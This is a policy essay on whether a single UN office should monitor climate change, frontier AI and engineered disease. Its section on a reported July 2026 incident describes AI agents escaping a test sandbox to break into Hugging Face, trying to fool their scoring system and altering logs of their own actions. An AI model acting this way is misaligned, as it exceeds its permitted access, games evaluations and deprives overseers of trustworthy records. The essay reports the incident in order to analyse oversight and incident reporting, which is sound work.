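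### AI: chips, training runs and evaluations

A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most capable AI systems, often called frontier AI. An AI division would want to know where the computing hardware is, how large the biggest training runs are, what the resulting models can do and what has gone wrong with them.

Hardware is the easiest part of AI development to monitor. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, and the largest data centres are visible from space. The number of chips also gives a rough limit on the size of a training run, the process in which a model learns from data. The number of operations in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed in use and the length of the run. A company that ran 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at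 40% of that speed for 100 days would perform about 3.5 × 10²⁶ operations. European law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so this run would be about 35 times the threshold.

An outsider could estimate the number of chips in a building from its power supply, but could not tell whether they were training a new model or answering customers' questions. The size of a training run is also only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, because better methods let developers get the same ability from less computing.

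Testers have to run a model to find out what it can do, and for a private model they need the company's permission or a legal right of access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests some models before release with the developers' cooperation. In August 2026 the European Union's AI Office gained the power to demand documents, carry out evaluations and request access to models, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web reported that the unit responsible had 36 people. A UN division would need similar staff and similar rights in every country with a frontier developer, and the UN's scientific panel on AI has neither.

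### AI: the break-in at Hugging Face

Incident reports are probably the hardest information to get. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a closed environment, with some of their safety filters switched off. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Researchers later identified about 1,200 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) that had exchanged messages during the tests. About 700 of them joined the attack.

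For a week, no one connected the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents, although OpenAI had the records that would have shown the link. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and on 16 July it announced that an AI agent system had attacked it. It had reported the attack to law enforcement but could not identify the model, according to Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox*. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. According to the same report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. An internal alert followed on 19 July, OpenAI found evidence against its own agents the next day, and it told the public on 21 July.

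A duty to report break-ins by AI models would achieve little unless developers also had a duty to search for them. If a UN division had asked every frontier developer whether its models were responsible for the breach Hugging Face announced on 16 July, OpenAI could have answered in good faith that it knew of nothing. It had missed several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic, another frontier developer, found three similar break-ins by its own models when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's announcement, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

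Even the duty to report had gaps. California's law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes this kind of safety test. An official from the state's emergency office told a hearing in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported.

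European law is less clear. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) think the EU's AI Act required OpenAI to report the attack, but might not require developers to report future ones. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The most worrying behaviour may well appear during such tests, so a UN division would need rules that clearly cover them.

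The division would also need the raw records. OpenAI gave two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. From the transcripts, METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers to their test and were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. The usual explanation of the attack had been that the agents were trying to steal the answers. Forlini writes that some agents had also tried to alter the logs of their own actions. Investigators would therefore need copies of the logs that the agents could not change.

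A California lawsuit suggests that voluntary disclosure can leave out many incidents. The state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company had told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had made only 27 public, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No court has yet tested the claim. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

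The number of AI incidents depends on what counts as one. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* cites one account of tens of thousands of incidents across several developers. The AI division would have to define "incident" before it could tell whether the problem was growing.

### Biotechnology

A dangerous engineered germ could come from a state weapons programme, a small group or an accident in a legitimate laboratory. Once it spread between people, it could travel around the world within weeks. A biotechnology division could notice the danger when someone ordered the DNA, when someone worked on the germ in a laboratory or when the first patients fell ill.

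Many laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. Responsible suppliers compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the main industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, hold about 80% of the market by its own estimate, and they screen voluntarily because no treaty requires it. Each company sees only its own orders, so a customer refused by one supplier can try another that doesn't know about the refusal. Some laboratories also make DNA on their own machines. A biotechnology division could set a common standard and run a confidential system for suppliers to warn each other. Companies might resist sharing their customers' research plans because some are valuable trade secrets.

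Laboratories are harder to monitor. Roughly fifty worldwide operate at the highest level of containment, where staff wear sealed suits or handle samples inside sealed cabinets. An outsider can usually find out where these laboratories are but not what happens inside. Many more work at the level below, and governments run some of the most sensitive ones. The WHO regularly inspects the two laboratories that hold the last known stocks of smallpox, in the United States and Russia. No international body routinely inspects the rest, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons, has no inspectors.

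The WHO already does much of the work on outbreaks. Under its health regulations, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious event and another 24 to notify the WHO if it could become an international emergency. The organisation also runs an early-warning centre in Berlin and a Swiss facility for sharing samples, both mentioned in Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*. But early reports of an outbreak rarely show whether the germ is natural. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in early January 2020, which helped others develop vaccines quickly. More than five years later, a WHO advisory group said that China had still not supplied information needed to rule out a laboratory accident, although most of the available evidence pointed to an animal source.

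The WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty meant to improve cooperation, on 20 May 2025, but it is not in force. They postponed its most contentious part, an annex on sharing germs and the products developed from them, and countries cannot begin to ratify the agreement until they adopt the annex. After another round of talks in November 2026, they again said they would finish it in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). The agreement will then need 60 ratifications to take effect. The United States stopped taking part in the negotiations in 2025 and left the WHO in January 2026.

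The dispute is mostly between richer and poorer countries. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have quick and easy access to data on new germs. Poorer countries waited a long time for COVID-19 vaccines, so they want a guarantee of vaccines and drugs in return. Some propose a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with the WHO, according to KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026). In September governments were still negotiating what "pathogen with pandemic potential" means, as Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*.

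A biotechnology division that asked for samples or genetic data would face the same dispute. Even if the agreement comes into force, it will not create a system for screening DNA orders or give the WHO power to search laboratories, so the division would have to take on both tasks.

### How the threats compare

The table separates solar geoengineering from the rest of climate change because the two have so little in common as problems for an inspector.

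| | Emissions and extreme warming | Solar geoengineering | Frontier AI | Engineered disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main actors | All countries, with a few large emitters causing most of the harm | One capable state, or possibly a company | A few developers, their customers, and anyone running a freely available model | States, small groups, or laboratories by accident |
| Time scale | Decades | Months for the cooling; years for the rebound after a sudden stop | Hours or days for a cyberattack; unknown for a wider loss of control | Weeks or months once it spreads |
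| What outsiders can observe | Temperature and gas levels very well; each country's emissions fairly well | A large programme well; a small trial or the culprit poorly | Large data centres fairly well; tests inside companies hardly at all | Outbreaks fairly well; DNA orders and laboratory work poorly |
| State or private control | Governments regulate mostly private emitters | Mostly states, with small private trials so far | Mostly private | Mixed |
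| Scientific agreement | Very strong on the cause of warming; weak on the chance of the worst cases | Strong that it would cool the planet; weak on side effects and whether to use it | Weak on whether and when it could threaten humanity | Strong that the danger is real; weak on its likelihood |

The divisions would need different kinds of staff because the threats develop at different speeds. A climate division could publish a careful report every few years, but the AI and biotechnology divisions would need people on duty at all hours. Those two divisions would also depend much more on private companies, which the UN has little experience of inspecting.

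### A case that crosses divisions

Some threats would involve more than one division. For example, an AI company in one country might suspect that its chatbot helped a customer in another country design a dangerous germ.

The company holds the first piece of information, the record of the conversation, and perhaps the customer's name and payment details. The process could fail at this point if nobody notices the record among many false alarms. If the chatbot had 500 million users, ten of whom were planning an attack, and the company's warning system caught all ten but wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 of the others, it would produce about 50,000 false alarms. The company's staff would have to narrow down the alarms before telling anyone, because a UN office could not investigate them all. If the customer had used a freely available model on a private computer, there might be no record for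 any company to find.

Once the company takes the suspicion seriously, it would probably tell the police or an intelligence agency in country A. Country A's government could warn country B, but it might keep the matter secret to protect its sources or the company, or because it distrusts country B. A UN office would find out only if country A chose to tell it or the company had a duty to report to the UN directly.

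A DNA supplier in country C may hold the second piece of information, an order from the same customer. The supplier might have found the order slightly odd but filled it anyway. The order would look much more serious to someone who had also seen the conversation. A combined office would be most useful here, if its AI division had the company's report and its biotechnology division could ask suppliers about the customer. Neither the AI company nor the supplier currently has to give the UN its records, and privacy law might prevent them from doing so voluntarily.

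Only country B can search the customer's home or laboratory. Its police might find a real plot or a student who asked foolish questions. They might also refuse to search, particularly if the customer works for the state.

If the search comes too late and people fall ill, the next information will come from hospitals in country B, and its health ministry will have to notify the WHO. The WHO's experts would know about the patients but might not know about the conversation or the order. They might treat the outbreak as natural for weeks while officials in country A held the evidence that it was not. Country B might also delay sharing samples, for the same reasons that have held up the pandemic agreement.

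Different UN officials could act at different stages. If the disease was spreading, the WHO's Director-General could declare an international emergency and recommend measures to governments. If a member state alleged that someone had used a biological weapon, the Secretary-General could send investigators, but they would need country B's permission to enter.

Action would do the most good before anyone had fallen ill, but at that stage there would be no outbreak to declare and no use of a weapon to investigate. The WHO could ask country B for an explanation, and the Secretary-General could take the suspicion to the Security Council under Article 99. The Council could order country B to open the laboratory, but country B could veto the order if it was a permanent member.

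## The case for one office over separate bodies

A combined office could connect evidence that separate bodies might miss, as in the case of the chatbot and the germ. Supporters of one office have to show that such advantages outweigh the cost of putting very different kinds of work under one head. Their argument has four premises:

1. Existential threats fall between the mandates of existing bodies.
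2. The threats interact, so a body that watches only one of them will miss part of the danger.
3. The skills needed to handle one threat carry over to the others.
4. One office commands more attention from governments than several would.

The four premises all describe benefits, so they do not strictly establish that one office would reduce the risk more than separate bodies would. Someone could accept all four and still prefer separate bodies because a combined office would be slow or because one dispute could halt all its work. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the benefits outweigh such drawbacks, and most of the disagreement is about that.

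### How well the premises hold

The premise about mandates is true of only some threats. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) maps the treaties and organisations that dealt with each catastrophic risk as of 2019. Rhodes and Kemp found no central body with the power to coordinate responses or look ahead for new dangers, and little or no governance of solar geoengineering and catastrophic uses of AI. Since then, governments have filled part of the AI gap with the European Union's AI Act and the UN's scientific panel. Wide gaps remain in the governance of geoengineering, DNA orders and laboratories.

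The climate treaties give the UN a clear mandate on emissions, so no such gap exists there, but governments do less than the problem requires. Even where a gap is real, a body for one threat could fill it as well as a combined office could. A separate treaty could cover geoengineering, for example.

A combined office would have a clearer advantage with threats nobody has thought of yet. The Global Priorities Project points out that few people at the start of the twentieth century could have foreseen nuclear weapons, climate change, engineered pandemics or AI as leading dangers. If each existing threat had its own body, none of them would be responsible for the next one. An office with three fixed divisions would have the same problem unless it employed people to look for new threats.

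The threats interact, but some links are much stronger than others. AI could already help someone design a pathogen. The link between disease and climate is more remote. A devastating pandemic could interrupt a large solar geoengineering programme, and the Global Priorities Project estimates that governments would have only a few months to restart it before warming began to rebound. The project also mentions global war as a possible cause of the interruption, but an office for climate, AI and biotechnology would have no nuclear division.

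Policies can also interact, so that solving one problem worsens another. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, give the example of hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries replaced ozone-destroying gases with HFCs, which turned out to be a climate problem. Over a century, the most common HFC warms the planet more than a thousand times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide. The treaty's members did not agree to cut back HFCs until 2016. A combined office might have warned them earlier, although they eventually dealt with the problem without one. Rhodes and Kemp think a UN-wide coordinating body could be useful if action on one catastrophic risk makes another worse, but they first want a closer study of where such conflicts occur.

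Staff in every division would need some of the same skills. They would have to judge the chance of events that have never happened, keep secrets, persuade governments to prepare and run exercises. According to the Global Priorities Project, a smallpox exercise that exposed poor preparation was part of the reason the US government bought enough vaccine in 2002 for every citizen. The same organisers could run an exercise on the escape of an AI system. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) describes a method for applying several lines of research to one practical question, and it would suit an office of this kind.

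But most of the work inside each division would be specialised. An expert on ice sheets cannot test an AI model, and a virologist cannot check a country's emissions. Cihon and colleagues note that separate organisations each have to pay for their own machine-learning experts, who are in great demand. Merging several AI bodies would save some of that money, but adding a climate division to an AI body would not.

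There is some evidence for handling AI and biotechnology together. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including officials from the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. Interviewees in both fields doubted that existing arrangements could cope with a catastrophe. Nathan and Hyams take this as a reason to see the governance of such technologies as a more unified problem, with common obstacles and perhaps common solutions. The sample was small and did not cover climate policy. Common obstacles are also weak evidence for a common office, because short-term thinking, one of the obstacles the interviewees described, also hampers unrelated areas such as pensions policy.

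The premise about attention is the hardest to test. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN's digital library and found that 67 of 97 mentions of existential risks concerned nuclear war. The other threats clearly lacked attention at the time, but a joint office would not necessarily bring them more. The Global Priorities Project cites a 1992 experiment in which people offered about $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. If governments react to danger similarly, an office for three threats might attract little more concern than an office for one.

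The word "existential" may also put leaders off. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to their usual vocabulary. Another hoped that within three to five years they could say "global catastrophic risk" to a general without sounding like someone preparing for doomsday. Governments have since accepted the language of existential risk in the Pact for the Future, so the word is probably less of an obstacle now.

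A central body can become influential. Cihon and colleagues cite the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. But WTO members can impose trade penalties on a country that breaks the rules, and an office that could only advise would have no similar means of enforcement, however many threats it covered.

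### Objections and replies

Climate change, AI and biotechnology may be different kinds of problem even if all three are called existential threats. According to *Democratising Risk*, abstract definitions can hide moral and empirical assumptions that affect which risks people prioritise. An AI policymaker told Nathan and Hyams that conversations in very general terms rarely produce much of value.

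The differences also mean that a single set of membership and voting rules would not suit every division of the office. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a body that China proposed in 2025, draws on an established theory that the rules of an international institution, such as who may join and how it decides, depend on the kind of cooperation problem it has to solve. An AI division could achieve a lot with a few governments and companies, while a biotechnology division would need nearly every country, because one careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe.

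One reply is that governments routinely combine unlike problems. Cihon and colleagues answer a similar objection to governing AI as a whole by noting that countries have environment ministries even though nobody can define exactly what the environment includes. Each division could also have its own committee of member states. This would work, but the more the committees differed, the less the office would gain from being one organisation.

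In a combined office, the best-known threat might take most of the staff and money. Suppose three separate bodies would receive $10 million each, and a combined office would attract $40 million because of its higher profile. If the office's spending were as uneven as the coverage of the threats in the documents in Boyd and Wilson's study, the leading threat would get $27.6 million and the other two $6.2 million each. Total spending would rise by a third, but two of the three threats would receive less. The leading threat would probably be climate change in most years, though in 2026 it might well be AI. The founders could guarantee each division a minimum share, but this would limit the head's freedom to move money to the greatest danger, which is one of the attractions of a combined budget.

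In a single office, a dispute over one threat could hold up work on the others. Disputes can cause such delays even within a single subject, as with the Pandemic Agreement, which countries cannot ratify until they settle its annex on sharing pathogens. If each division's programme had an 80% chance of approval and the three decisions were independent, a package that needed all three approvals would have a 51% chance of passing.

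The most obvious difficulty with a combined office is the United States, which has left both the Paris Agreement and the WHO. A government that dislikes international climate and health bodies might stay out of the combined office, which would leave the AI division without the country most important to its work.

Separate votes on each division would reduce this problem. Supporters can also argue that a package makes bargains possible. For instance, small island states might support AI inspections in return for a stronger climate division. Such bargains happen in trade talks, but they take time. Cihon and colleagues compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts of 26% in eight months. In the Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38%. The later talks also covered many more subjects, so the comparison cannot show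 how much of the delay came from combining issues.

The Global Priorities Project itself warns that a weak office could let other agencies feel relieved of the task, which is plausible but largely untested. The project raises the same worry about commissioners who speak for future generations, and admits there is little evidence on how well such institutions work. The UN Environment Programme is a partial comparison. It is supposed to coordinate the UN's environmental agreements, but Rhodes and Kemp say it is under-resourced and has struggled to do so. They do not report that other bodies neglected the environment as a result. A founding resolution could reduce the danger by leaving each agency's duties in place and requiring each agency to publish what it does about the threats in its field.

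Existing agencies would probably resist a new office. Asked why newly designed systems fail, a UN policy lead on health security told Nathan and Hyams, "It's turf battles, it's mission creep." Another official said that international civil servants worry about rival UN agencies getting a bigger budget or mandate. Supporters usually promise that the new office will not take anyone's staff, money or responsibilities. But an office that keeps this promise is likely to be weak, and the WHO and other agencies would have good reason to oppose one strong enough to be taken seriously.

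### The debate over centralised governance

Most of the scholarly debate concerns AI alone. A combined office would centralise governance in two steps, first bringing together the work on each threat and then putting all three threats under one body. Evidence that AI needs a central body would support the first step much more than the second.

Cihon and colleagues drew on the history of other international institutions and found two advantages of a central body. It would have more political power, and it would be cheaper to run and take part in. The lower cost matters to poorer countries, which cannot send delegates to dozens of separate meetings. It is also one of the better arguments for covering all three threats together, since a small diplomatic mission could follow one office more easily than three.

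They also found two problems with a central body. First, it is slow to set up and hard to change. It also gives companies a single target for lobbying, although rich companies are better placed than anyone else to lobby many institutions at once. Second, it has to choose between broad membership and strict rules. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement dropped many legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country still left twice.

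Separate bodies could help or hurt in two other ways. They may contradict one another, or they may gradually coordinate, as many separate trade agreements did before the WTO absorbed them. They also let governments pick the body that suits them. Rich countries did this when they moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and finally into the WTO, despite poorer countries' protests. Campaigners against landmines also switched forums, leaving a deadlocked one to win a ban.

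Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body for "a set of coherent issues" could be beneficial, but that a bad one might be "a fate worse than fragmentation". Climate, AI and biotechnology are hardly a coherent set. AI, engineered disease and solar geoengineering come closer, since solar geoengineering has more in common with the other two than with the slow work of cutting emissions.

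Boyd and Wilson write about existential risk in general, but their proposal does not require a single office. They urge UN members to seek action on the neglected threats of AI, synthetic biology, geoengineering and supervolcanoes, as the UN already does for nuclear war and near-Earth objects, which it handles through separate bodies.

The number of separate AI institutions has kept growing. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* summarises a 2025 study that examined more than a hundred of them and found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only weak differences in what they do. Cihon and colleagues had wanted to see whether scattered bodies would organise themselves to fill gaps. This overlap suggests that they have done so poorly, at least up to 2025.

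*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that a network of institutions may suit AI better than a single point of control. It cites the economist Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage water and fisheries through many overlapping institutions, which lets people try different rules and learn from the results. This is an advantage for ordinary AI regulation, but much less of one for an existential threat, because a failure could leave nobody alive to learn from it. AI is also harder to monitor than a fishery, where users can watch each other's boats, because outsiders see very little of what happens inside an AI company.

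*From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) questions whether the structure of institutions is the main problem. It compares how the United States, the European Union and China describe AI as a security matter, and concludes that they may not be trying to govern the same thing. If so, an AI division would bring the disagreement into the office without resolving it.

Matthijs Maas, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, published a book on the subject in 2025. According to a review essay, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he resists the search for a single blueprint and sees possibilities in a fragmented, changing system. The reviewer replies that nobody can separate the design of institutions from the distribution of power, and that Maas's "we" obscures the differences between states, international bodies and technology companies. Cihon and colleagues had raised a similar doubt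 about the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which had strong American support from the start and may simply have institutionalised American power. A combined office without such a backer might gain little from being central.

### Three designs in between

The UN could connect work on climate change, AI and biotechnology without a full merger by creating a small coordinating unit, a joint early-warning desk that serves separate agencies, or separate bodies that report to one council.

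**A small coordinating unit** would have perhaps ten or twenty staff, who would look for gaps and ask existing agencies to fill them. The Global Priorities Project has proposed a team like this inside an existing UN body. The case for such a unit depends on the premises about gaps and interactions. Its staff would need only skills that apply across risks, such as forecasting and running exercises, because the agencies would keep their specialists. The unit could support the Chief Executives Board, where the heads of the UN's agencies already meet. UNDRR and the International Science Council, an association of scientific organisations, did some of the groundwork in a 2023 briefing note on hazards that could become catastrophic or existential. The main danger is that agencies would ignore the unit, as the UN Environment Programme's record suggests.

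**A joint early-warning desk** would collect reports from companies, laboratories and governments, look for connections between them and alert whichever agency could act. In the chatbot case, its staff could make the connection without any merger. The WHO and the international organisations for food and animal health set up a joint system in 2006 to share warnings of animal diseases, including those that can spread to people. The argument for the desk depends almost entirely on the premise that threats interact. The desk would not need special public attention, and its staff would need to know only enough about each threat to recognise a serious report.

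The desk would be most useful for AI and engineered disease, the two threats that develop fastest. It could also pass on satellite evidence of unexplained particles in the stratosphere, but it would have little to do on emissions. The desk would also need someone to alert. No UN agency has the job of responding to an AI system that escapes its developer's control, so somebody would have to take on that job first.

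**Separate bodies under one council** would each have their own experts, members and rules. Their heads would report regularly to the same group of governments, which could compare the threats and settle disputes between the bodies. This design relies on the hope that a council would give the threats more attention together than they would get apart, and does not need the premise about shared skills. Reports alone may achieve little. Specialized agencies, for example, already report to the UN's Economic and Social Council, which cannot give them orders. A quarrel between council members over climate could also spoil their discussion of AI, although the separate bodies could keep working.

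| Design | Gaps between mandates | Interacting threats | Skills that carry over | More attention for one body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full combined office | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed |
| Small coordinating unit | Needed | Needed | General skills only | Helpful |
| Joint early-warning desk | Only gaps in information | Essential | Only for sorting reports | Not needed |
| Separate bodies under one council | Needed for each new body | Helpful | Not needed | Essential |

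The early-warning desk relies on the fewest doubtful premises, and it could test one of them. After five years, its records would show how many serious reports involved more than one threat. If many did, governments could merge the agencies that most often needed each other's information. They would probably start with AI and biotechnology, and might never need to include the people who review emissions reports.

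## Whether the Security Council can treat these threats as its business

In the case of the chatbot and the germ, only the Security Council could have ordered country B to open its laboratory. The Council can give such orders under Chapter VII once it finds a "threat to the peace". The Charter's drafters chose that phrase in 1945 with wars between states in mind, but the Council has since applied it to an epidemic. A veto blocked a mild draft resolution on climate change in 2021, and the Council has held five formal meetings on AI and related technologies without settling whether AI could count as such a threat.

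### What counts as a threat to the peace

The UN Charter does not define a "threat to the peace". Under Article 39 the Council decides case by case, and no court regularly reviews its decisions. In 1995 a defendant challenged the Council's powers before the war crimes tribunal that the Council had created for the former Yugoslavia. The appeals judges called a threat to the peace "more of a political concept", but said the Council must stay within the Charter's purposes and principles.

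After finding a threat to the peace, the Council must decide separately on any sanctions or orders. The finding matters partly because Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Council is enforcing its decisions under Chapter VII. Without that exception, a government that had signed no inspection treaty could lawfully turn inspectors away from a private laboratory or data centre.

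An office that only gave advice would not need such a finding. Under Article 34, the Council would also not need one to investigate a situation that might lead to international friction.

The Council used the term sparingly during the Cold War, for example against white minority rule in Rhodesia in 1966. In January 1992 the leaders of its member states declared that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. That December the Council found that the human tragedy in Somalia, where civil war had helped cause a famine, was itself a threat, and authorised troops to protect aid deliveries.

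In 2001 the Council called all international terrorism a threat to the peace, and in 2004 it said the same of the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Neither finding was limited to a particular country. Resolution 1540, also from 2004, requires every state to outlaw attempts by private groups to make or acquire such weapons. The Council could therefore act under these precedents against terrorists who were engineering a germ. Acting on an accident in a legitimate laboratory would need a different argument, and the closest precedent is the Council's response to Ebola.

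### Ebola and the climate draft

On 18 September 2014 the Council unanimously adopted resolution 2177, which about 130 states had co-sponsored. It found that the "unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa" was a threat to international peace and security. By then the disease had killed more than 2,500 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Liberia and Sierra Leone had come through civil wars, and UN peacekeepers were still in Liberia. The Council reasoned that the outbreak could cause unrest and undo the progress these countries had made since the wars. The governments of all three countries wanted the Council's help.

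The resolution did not cite Chapter VII, and it was more a request for help than a set of orders. The Council urged governments to send medical staff and field hospitals, and called on them to lift travel restrictions that were isolating the three countries. Australia, then an elected member of the Council, voted for the resolution but stopped issuing visas to people from the affected countries the next month. Canada soon did much the same. The Council had shown that it could call a disease a threat to the peace, but it had not changed how governments behaved.

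The Council was more cautious about COVID-19. In July 2020 it unanimously adopted a resolution calling the pandemic "likely to endanger" international peace and security. That wording comes from Chapter VI of the Charter, on settling disputes peacefully, and falls short of an Article 39 finding. The resolution came sixteen weeks after the WHO described the outbreak as a pandemic. The delay was largely due to a disagreement between China, which wanted the text to mention the WHO, and the United States, which did not.

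Ireland and Niger proposed the climate draft resolution of 13 December 2021, and 113 states co-sponsored it. It would have made climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict, and asked the Secretary-General for a report within two years. Twelve members voted for it, India voted against, China abstained and Russia vetoed it.

Supporters argued that warming was already making conflicts worse, for instance in the Sahel, where drought increases competition for land and water, and that the Council needed better information about this. Russia objected to an automatic link between climate and security, arguing that this would politicise a scientific and economic question and distract the Council from the real causes of wars. India argued that climate policy belongs in the UN climate negotiations, where every country has a say and richer countries have promised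 money and deeper cuts in emissions. China also wanted richer countries to keep those promises.

The draft probably failed because it would have given the Council a permanent new area of work, whereas resolution 2177, on Ebola, dealt with one emergency in countries that wanted help. Its demands on governments can hardly have been the reason, because they were lighter than those in the Ebola resolution. A standing climate division under the Council would be much more like the failed draft than like resolution 2177. The prospects for such a division may also have worsened since the vote. The United States voted for the draft under President Biden, but its opposition had helped to stop a similar German text in 2020, and it has now left the Paris Agreement.

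### What the Council has done about AI

The Council held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. None of the meetings in the table appears to have produced a resolution or a statement by the whole Council.

| Date | Convened by | Subject | Speakers from outside governments and the UN staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | Risks and opportunities of AI | Jack Clark of Anthropic; the AI researcher Yi Zeng |
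| 19 December 2024 | United States | AI in conflicts | The AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | AI and international law, peace and security | The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Yejin Choi |
| 23 September 2026 | France | Safety risks of frontier AI | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, and Bengio |
| 24 November 2026 | Latvia | Resolving conflicts as technology changes | The Red Cross, the International Peace Institute and Microsoft |

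At the first meeting, China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse" and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia doubted that the Council should be discussing AI. Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body to help govern AI and mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as one possible model.

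Antony Blinken, Secretary of State in the Biden administration, chaired the second meeting, in December 2024. UN Press' *Security Council Debates Use of Artificial Intelligence in Conflicts* reports that Li proposed an international network of AI research centres that would share resources and set norms, and that Russia warned against rules led by the West. Two months earlier the Council had unanimously adopted a statement on scientific developments in general, which members could agree on partly because it committed them to very little. UN Press' *At Security Council Briefing, Experts Voice Concern over Impact of Scientific Developments* (2024) reports that members reaffirmed the Council's main responsibility for peace and acknowledged that science can help it carry out that task.

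The American position had hardened by September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the third meeting that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to govern AI, according to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*. Other governments wanted the Council to do more. WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword* reports that the Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, said the Council must "rise to govern the age of AI" as it had once risen to the challenge of nuclear weapons, and that Sierra Leone wanted it to promote human control over military AI.

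Greece also issued a joint statement on AI with Slovenia, France and Denmark on 31 December 2025. The other eleven Council members did not sign it. The four promised to "remain seized" of what AI means for the Council's work, meaning they would keep it under consideration, but took no position on how to govern AI. The Stimson Center attributes this caution to disagreement among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

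### The meeting of September 2026

According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the fourth meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable AI systems, including the chance that people lose control of them. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that another OpenAI agent had got into a government health database.

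France argued that AI falls within the Council's remit because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain. This argument is cautious because the Council has already called the spread of such weapons a threat to the peace. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond*, a European diplomat gave a newer reason, that algorithms reacting to one another might one day start a war. Neither argument shows that an AI system out of its developer's control is a threat if no weapon or war is involved.

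Amodei told the Council that misuse and loss of control were both grave enough for it to consider. He suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then setting common standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he wanted an international system for reporting serious safety incidents. An AI division could run such a system, although Amodei does not appear to have asked for a new office.

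Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and pointed to times when rival countries had cooperated over a powerful new technology. Delangue asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents, but he considered the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries a bigger risk than powerful AI itself. He added that frightening stories lead to bad decisions. The Indian Express reports that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Tighter controls on models could therefore also hinder defenders.

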